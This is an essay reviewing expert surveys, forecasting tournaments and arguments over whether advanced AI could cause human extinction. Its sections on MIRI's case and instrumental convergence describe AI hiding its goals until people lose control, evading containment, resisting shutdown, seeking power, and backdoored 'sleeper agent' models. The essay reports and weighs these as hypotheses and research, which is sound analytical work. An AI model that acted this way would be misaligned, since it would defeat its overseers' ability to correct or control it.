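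The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from 5% straight to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Only about 10% of the researchers replied. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 51% to roughly 4%. That is very unlikely, but nobody knows how much the missing answers skewed the result, or in which direction. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the venues it drew names from. The answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

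Self-selection can have a very large effect. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a public event on the subject, and their mean estimate before it began was 50.5%. They also answered a slightly different question, which referred to "unimpeded" AI development.

We can't infer what a researcher wants done from a high estimate alone. In the fourth survey, 34% of respondents preferred faster AI progress over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% preferred a slower one. More respondents were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A person can consistently think that a catastrophe has a 10% chance and that something else is more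 pressing this year, though holding both views is odd if the 10% is a considered estimate.

### What forecasters say

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions) spent several months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider it the best exercise of its kind, although they don't think governments should use its numbers.

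The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians rose to 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to be persuasive.

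Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because trained forecasters have often beaten specialists. The tournament's record on AI since then gives some reason for doubt. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so. A forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves without misjudging how dangerous it is, but an estimate of the danger by 2100 depends partly on that speed.

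The Institute next tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues report on 22 participants. Those worried about AI put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two sides looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

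The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing as well as extinction. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and which outcomes to count.

The Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and checks their predictions as the dates arrive. Portfolio reports that the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article says the panel also considered the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg calls these surveys the best attempt it knows of. Asked whether AI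 will kill everyone, it answered "probably not", but still considered the odds worryingly high.

Other experts have used a far lower threshold. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years if developers add no further safeguards. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a severe financial accident could qualify without killing anyone.

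| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2.13% |
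| MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost within five years, without new safeguards | 10% |

Three of these rows give a figure of 10% or 12%, each for a different event. A newspaper could report all three as "experts see a one in ten chance of catastrophe".

### Why informed people disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with eight technical terms. Then they read one of four short articles and rated the statements again.

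The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The clusters disagreed less about whether the subject deserves attention, and 77% of all participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

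Those who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Only 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism.

The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival) had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The articles changed participants' views little,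 if at all, although five minutes of reading is a weak test.

Koçak and colleagues' study of podcast interviews found that most root disagreements concern causes and forecasts. Claims about the present made up 38.6% of the premises in the arguments about extinction, about twice their share of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up only 10.7% of the premises, less than half their share of the disagreements. Optimists and pessimists cite many facts about current AI and mostly accept each other's, but they disagree about what those facts lead to. The pessimists describe AI as something that emerges from training in ways its makers can't foresee, while the optimists describe it as something people design. Field found a similar division between agent and tool using a different method.

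Neither study can establish who is right, but both suggest that a gap like the one between 20% and 0.12% reflects specific beliefs about how AI works. People can examine those beliefs, but they can't identify them from the percentages alone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, because nobody has an estimation method that could persuade a reasonable sceptic. They don't object to forecasting in general, and they welcome forecasts of AI's performance or its economic effects.

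One way to persuade a sceptic would be to count past cases, known as the *reference class*, as Knight's fire insurer does. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents. None of these involves building something more intelligent than ourselves or losing control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two things.

Another way would be to deduce the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, even though no one has seen a civilisation-ending impact. They have counted thousands of small ones, they know how frequency falls as size increases, and they can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects AI research to human extinction.

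The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgment, backed by the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that even a very long record would not expose someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, each with a different set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, an examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

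These numbers are so large mainly because only 1% of the events in the test are rare and the two people never forecast the same event. An examiner could instead look only at rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were correct, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A few hundred forecasts could therefore expose a large exaggeration. But they would have to be about something other than human extinction, so it would still be doubtful whether the forecaster's skill applies to extinction, and most of the argument depends on that doubt.

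Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In some circles, a high P(doom) signals commitment. Published medians can also anchor later estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) may show a similar effect. It put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, and their answer matched the median of the latest human survey. The models learned from human writing, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

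One of their arguments that forecasts are inflated is less convincing. They point out that a forecaster unsure between a very low and a fairly high probability will get the best expected score under a scoring rule by stating the average. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 10% should say about 5%. That is much higher than 0.01%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the correct number to use in a calculation like the one about the pause.

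The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on the direction of any bias. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it has to explain why to the companies and researchers who lose out, and "forecasters said 3%" is a poor explanation when the forecasters can't show how they arrived at it.

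### What the replies establish

Some of the replies apply the objection to the critics' own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commented under their essay that this is hard to know if such risks are so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a P(doom) of 15%, which Lina Khan gave when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, as about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. They were commenting on the label rather than giving their own probability, but they evidently found a figure the clearest way to make the point.

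In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues more generally that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Institutions already try harder to avoid the more harmful kinds of error. Emergency departments admit many patients who turn out to be healthy to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss an existential risk, since wrongly dismissing one would be about the worst error possible.

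Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's management had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and its engineers at about 1 in 100. Neither group had data from large trials. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough estimate was close. This is encouraging for expert estimates, though these experts had built and tested the shuttle's parts, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

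Price also considers the objection that the principle would let anyone halt anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they reject those probabilities. But the claim that the numbers are unreliable is not enough to justify ignoring the risk. In the example with the two measures, ignoring it would require confidence that p is below 1 in 80,000, and no reference class, theory or track record supports that either.

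Price's argument therefore holds for inexpensive measures such as research, monitoring and contingency plans. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3% both easily justify the research programme. The argument gives much weaker support to the pause, which needs a p above 1.25%. The superforecasters' median is below that threshold and the experts' is above it, and there is no agreed way to decide between them. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification is compelling here because the costs are large and other people would bear them.

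Even if everyone agreed on p, the decision about the pause would depend just as much on how the pause would affect the risk. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. They also warn that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

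Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI risk has no such natural baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. If two people both put the risk at 3%, one may be assuming a great deal of future safety work and the other almost none, and the surveys do not include a question about this.

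## The case that catastrophe is the likely outcome

The medians in these surveys and tournaments run from 0.38% to 10% for extinction or something comparably bad. A few researchers put the probability far higher. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president.

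### A near-certainty with a condition

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be an hour after it lands in hot water, but it is easy to predict that the cube will melt. They think it is an easy call that superintelligence would kill people, though they accept that when it will arrive and how it would kill them are hard calls.

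MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, accepts that people could in principle build superintelligence safely, but says the research could easily take several generations and calls for a worldwide ban in the meantime. MIRI's research leaders also put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. This claim goes further than the book's title because it includes the chance that somebody builds superintelligence at all. If other routes to extinction add little, the estimate implies a more than 90% chance that somebody builds it and a more than 90% chance of extinction if they do.

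Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reconstructed the book's argument to try out a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety claim. In their version, four subclaims all have to be true. They also list some examples of relevant evidence, which fit the subclaims roughly as follows:

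| Subclaim | What it means | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Current techniques can produce superintelligence | Test scores that rise from one generation of models to the next |
| Unaligned | Developers can't specify or inspect the AI's goals, those goals favour seeking power, and indifference to people is enough to kill them | Experiments on small trained agents; theoretical work on what agents with any goal would do |
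| Overpowers | The AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity and evades containment | Analyses of the cyber, financial and physical means open to an AI; research on how slowly institutions respond |
| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and the AI hides its goals until people have lost control | None among their examples |

The book's conditional claim does not strictly depend on the first subclaim. A person can doubt that present methods will ever produce superintelligence and still believe that a superintelligence built with them would kill everyone.

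### Whether present methods can reach superintelligence

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best human scientists. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not enlarge the human brain much further without making birth or walking harder, whereas a company can often add computing power by connecting more chips. In three days, a program called AlphaGo Zero went from playing Go at random to playing better than any human, without studying human games. MIRI also expects AI systems to speed up AI research, which would produce better systems that speed it up further.

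The evidence here is mostly measurement and extrapolation. Barrett and colleagues broadly accept that capability has been linked to computing power in the past, but leave open whether the link will hold up to superintelligence. Go is also a favourable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, whereas a program that designs medicines may have to wait months for each result.

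### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a learning procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until its behaviour scores well. They do not write the system's goals. MIRI describes such systems as "grown" and argues that good scores are little evidence of what a system will pursue elsewhere. A system can pursue a goal without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but always plays to win.

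MIRI's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet people did not end up wanting to have as many descendants as possible. Among other things, they ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for developers' goals, which would work well enough in training but stop serving those goals once an AI had far more options.

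The analogy with evolution is suggestive but inexact. Evolution could not inspect early humans, notice their sweet tooth and adjust the next generation, whereas developers can do something like this with AI systems. MIRI replies that such corrections change how a system behaves but not what it pursues, much as a tamer can train a tiger not to bite without making it care about people.

Experiments give partial support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still get round obstacles but had learned the wrong goal. This happened much less often when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, which suggests that more varied training can help. Barrett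 and colleagues point out that researchers have shown this effect in narrow systems but disagree about whether it extends to language models.

MIRI also cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, in which a model kept instructions hidden during safety tests. The researchers had planted the instructions, so the study shows that training can leave dangerous behaviour in place, but not that training creates it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the incidents of 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

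Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would reason its way to good values however it was trained. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings converge on moral truths, and that an AI might recognise such truths without acting on them.

### Why ignorance about goals might favour catastrophe

All this shows that training *can* produce the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it almost certainly will, because they think only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good ones. Humans need air, water, food, moderate temperatures and much else to survive. Hardly any of the states of the world that an AI might try to bring about include these conditions, unless the AI specifically aims to preserve them. An AI with the goal of covering the planet with computers would remove these conditions as a side effect.

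Those who think catastrophe is likely do not treat ignorance as a reason for even odds. MIRI compares that mistake to thinking that a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning because it will either win or lose. It argues that most of the possible outcomes for humanity are catastrophic.

The lottery comparison is right about even odds, but it leaves out that people know roughly how many tickets there are and that each is equally likely to win. Nobody has a list of possible AI goals, and training does not select goals at random.

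Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pressed this objection in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They were mainly attacking a related argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that only pretend to be aligned because so many different goals would lead them to pretend. They pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has to learn a rule that gives a yes or no answer for each of 1,024 cases, and sees the right answers for 1,000 of them. More than 16 million rules (2²⁴) fit those answers, and only one is right about all 24 remaining cases. If training picked among those rules at random, the network would do no better on new cases than a coin toss. Real networks usually do far better because training strongly favours some rules over others.

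Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied in essence that Belrose and Pope should have weighted each rule by how many settings of a network's internal numbers produce it. Simple rules tend to have far more such settings than complicated ones, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn. It could still favour bad goals if they are simpler than good ones, or easier for training to find.

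The reply defends counting as a method but does not show that good goals are rare. "Do what the developers intend" might be a simple goal for a system that has already learned a lot about people. "Do whatever gets a high rating" might be simpler still, and would fit the training scores even better wherever raters make mistakes. Nobody can yet measure which of these goals training favours in a system capable of long-term plans. The range of goals that would avoid catastrophe is also uncertain, since people might survive under an AI that cared about them only slightly.

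Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out a careful version of the small-target argument without taking a side. Their hypothesis is that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. The argument for it has four steps:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because it is hard to define ideas such as happiness, or even being alive, in terms of physics.
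2. An imperfect goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything in them could serve as a resource.
3. Enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and environment. People are also likely to object before then, which gives the AI a reason to remove them early.
4. Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful AI. It could work through people, build other machines, dismantle the restrictions or do something its designers never imagined.

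The hypothesis covers only the limit of extreme optimisation, and Kovarik and colleagues do not estimate how much optimisation would be too much. An AI could be far more capable than any person and still fall short of that limit.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The second and third steps rely on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro described it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI designing batteries and an AI proving theorems could both benefit from more computers. Each would also make less progress on its task if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal.

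Competition for resources can put agents in conflict even when their goals are compatible. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two people would compete for it.

AI Impacts questions whether an AI with a goal would have to pursue it so zealously. The argument works best for an agent that tries to get as much as possible of what it values, regardless of the harm to everything else. A person can want a tidy garden without trying to seize the water supply, and an AI's goals might be similarly modest. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which defends the pessimistic view, accepts that some convergence is not enough and that a wide variety of goals would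 have to favour strategies that kill everyone.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the idea mathematically in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. In a simple version, how much the agent wants each possible outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent chooses rationally. If each option leads to a single known outcome, all options are equally likely to be the best, so there is no convergence. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices.

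- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose one option has a certain outcome and each of two others is a coin-toss between two outcomes. The value of a coin-toss is the average of two scores, so it tends to be middling. If the scores follow a bell curve, the certain option is the best of the three about 37% of the time, slightly more than a third. It is also the worst equally often.
- **Keeping one's desires.** An agent whose desires changed would later make choices that its present desires count against.
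- **Keeping choices open.** Suppose one option leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose later between two. The best of the three outcomes lies behind the second option two-thirds of the time.

Gallow finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. The third bias might make an AI less likely to accept shutdown, since an AI that is off makes no more choices. It gives less reason to expect an AI to kill everyone, because extinction permanently rules out every future with people in it.

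Much depends on the assumption that a superintelligence's desires are random, which Gallow uses to define precisely what it would do "by default". But companies want systems that finish long and difficult projects, so training might favour goals such as "complete as many projects as possible". An AI with that goal would have a clear use for energy and computers.

Christian Tarsney defends part of the older view in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He uses decision theory to define power and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents with many different goals have reason to seek it. But the claim may often predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, control of a bank might be more useful to one AI, and control of a chemical plant to another. The claim predicts more when an agent has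 a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal.

Tarsney's result makes two of the four subclaims depend on each other. An AI has the clearest reason to seek power over humanity when it would probably succeed, so anyone who doubts that an AI could overpower people should also be less sure that it would try.

Neither philosopher's model includes people, factories or anything else that an AI might dismantle. Kovarik and colleagues think that a model could test the argument for extinction only if nearly everything in it could be modified and human extinction were a possible outcome. Yet to provide a proof, the model would also have to be simple enough for experts to work out the AI's best strategy. The researchers suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

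Rendall and colleagues describe another way powerful AI could come to seek power. Governments want AI that serves their own interests, and governments that do not put power first may lose influence to those that do. The developers of the most capable systems could therefore want them to expand a state's influence, so the systems could seek power even if training gives them exactly the intended goals.

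### Whether humans would lose

MIRI compares a conflict with superintelligence to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which a spectator can expect to win without being able to predict its moves. As a lower bound on superintelligence, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than people, so that each week they do about two centuries of thinking. A 21st-century army would crush one from the 11th century, and MIRI expects superintelligence to open a similar gap in technology.

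In chess, however, both sides start with equal forces and only the moves matter, whereas a superintelligence might start with no army, no factories and an owner who can cut its power. MIRI accepts that thinking 10,000 times faster doesn't mean inventing 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. It expects an AI to get around this by planning carefully, as the engineers of space probes do, and by using very small machines or engineered microbes that can multiply and run experiments quickly. It also expects the AI to make itself useful or stay hidden until it can win.

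Rendall and colleagues report a disagreement about a narrower case, in which one state uses superintelligence to disarm another. Some analysts think a superintelligence could find the rival's submarines or stop its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts. If he is right, the much more intelligent side does not always win. Both sides of the debate rely on theory and comparisons with past wars, since nobody has tested anything close to this.

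### Whether the first failure would be the last

Engineers usually make new technology safe by learning from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because people would have to get it right on what MIRI calls the first critical try. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left.

Extinction is final by definition, but the claim that people would get no useful warning beforehand is more controversial. MIRI argues that an AI with no chance of seizing power is in a different situation from one that has a real chance, so good behaviour in the first case is weak evidence of good behaviour in the second. Similarly, watching how someone uses power in a board game would not show how they would govern a country, especially if they knew they were being watched.

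In one of the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Roman Yampolskiy compares keeping superintelligence safe to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

Gradual progress, which Yann LeCun expects, would weaken the argument but not refute it. A commenter on the forum version of *The problem* estimated that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. This is one person's guess, but it illustrates how much could depend on the period before superintelligence. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a law and security publication, lists three questions they leave open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing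 humanity.

### Where the confidence comes from

The claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, rather than a serious danger, depends mostly on the small-target argument. Experiments show that training sometimes produces unintended goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares need it to produce lethal ones almost every time. The lack of warning matters nearly as much, since developers who saw the wrong goals in time might correct them. Both claims rest largely on theory and analogy. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, so better evidence that AI capabilities are rising would not make up for the limited empirical support for these two claims.

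Barrett and colleagues sort safety arguments by how far anyone can check them. Engineers can test an existing machine directly. For a new machine of a familiar kind, they can rely on earlier models and mature theory. Superintelligence belongs in the last of the four groups, where reviewers can't check the answer or the argument against experience, so they have to judge the quality of the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues suspect it would be difficult to answer every significant objection to the book's case. They also note that its framing leaves out new ways of training AI that might be safer.

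### What the extinction view shares with the dominance view

People who reject the book's conclusion often accept much of its account of what AI will be able to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three groups. Under the *extinction doctrine*, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or is permanently disempowered. Under the *dominance doctrine*, whoever builds superintelligence first gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the balance of power between states.

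The first two groups think superintelligence may arrive soon. They expect AI to automate AI research, so that a small lead grows into an unbeatable one. They agree that a superintelligence that escaped control could outmanoeuvre any attempt to contain it. Amadori and colleagues point out that the groups disagree about whether developers will learn to control superintelligence in time. In 2023 OpenAI set itself the goal of solving the main technical problems of alignment within four years. According to MIRI, it disbanded the team responsible ten months later.

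This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both groups have drawn on the same small literature, including Bostrom's book, so their views are not independent. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that warn about superintelligence, and other people might have drawn the categories differently. Still, the comparison shows that an argument between the two groups would have to be about control. News of a more capable model should make both more confident about capability, but it gives neither a reason to adopt the other's view of control.

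Catastrophe is also possible under the dominance view. If one government or company used an obedient superintelligence to rule permanently, the rest of humanity would lose its ability to steer the future. Amadori and colleagues add that a small group, or even a single engineer with a hidden way into the system, might seize power from an elected government.

### Significant but not overwhelming risk

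Many people who take these arguments seriously are far from certain. Rendall and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones, and that no scenario is a foregone conclusion. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team, put the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a range of 10% to 25%, which includes catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse.

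The simplest form of the argument for such views, as AI Impacts states it, is that superhuman AI systems may have goals, that those goals may be extremely bad for people, and that the systems may achieve them. Each step seems to have a substantial probability, so the probability of the conclusion is too large to ignore, though multiplying the probabilities of such steps has its own problems.

This version requires much less evidence because it doesn't depend on how rare good goals are. If training produces dangerous goals in one powerful system out of ten, and people fail to catch half of those, the risk per system is 5%. The coin experiment doesn't show whether "one in ten" is right, but it makes a figure of exactly zero hard to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a world with many such systems would not avoid disaster for long. At 5% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster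 among 20 independent systems is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). However, systems trained in similar ways would not be independent, and developers might learn from the first few.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes *decisive* risk, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms build up and interact. AI-driven manipulation might make people distrust the news and one another, while cyberattacks weaken essential services and job losses strain public finances. Society could withstand any one of these harms, but together they could leave it so fragile that an otherwise manageable shock, such as a severe blackout during a disputed election, leads to irreversible collapse.

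Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a quieter process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. If AI can fill those roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose the means to make them do so. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in another. For example, people who no longer earn much may find it harder to influence politicians, who may then do less to protect people's incomes.

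*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which a similar process kills nearly everyone, though nobody intends it. Robots become cheap and popular, some countries give them legal rights, and the robots come to make and buy most of what the economy produces. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they are a small minority with little money or political power, and most of them eventually starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as an avoidable possibility and do not estimate its probability.

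The gradual route to catastrophe requires people to keep handing over power to AI, even as the results get worse, until they can no longer reverse course. This could happen without a superintelligence with hidden goals or a sudden decisive advantage. People might have plenty of warning and many chances to change the rules, but each company or country would expect to fall behind its rivals if it stopped first.

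## The case for coexistence, cooperation or limited AI

People who expect humanity to survive advanced AI have different reasons for thinking so. Some think people will keep power over AI systems however capable those systems become. Others think AI may become powerful but have good reasons to leave people alone, or to trade with them. These arguments start from different assumptions, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

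### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for limited AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two critics of extinction forecasts. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but they reject accounts that treat it as something like a separate species. They mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

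Their main claim is that a long path separates a new capability from its effects on society. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan divides this path into four stages:

1. **Invention.** Researchers develop new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Early adoption.** Individuals learn to use the products, for example to make simple apps.
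4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, laws and working habits change to take advantage of them.

Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last is usually the least predictable. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also cite a survey of American doctors in which the share who had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% a year later.

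Another of their examples supports the argument less clearly. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Then in August 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT select the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. A single product change thus removed much of the delay in adoption.

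Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance quickly, so they told readers not to count GPT-5's disappointing reception as evidence for their view, or the next breakthrough as evidence against it. The relevant evidence is how people use AI and how much authority they give it. They also made some predictions that are easier to test, including that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people.

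The argument about safety depends on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is the ability to change the world. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes the original essay's criticism that the word "intelligence" blurs the two. An AI might design a better power station than any engineer and still have no authority to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. On this view, a future of limited AI could include systems that far exceed people at many tasks.

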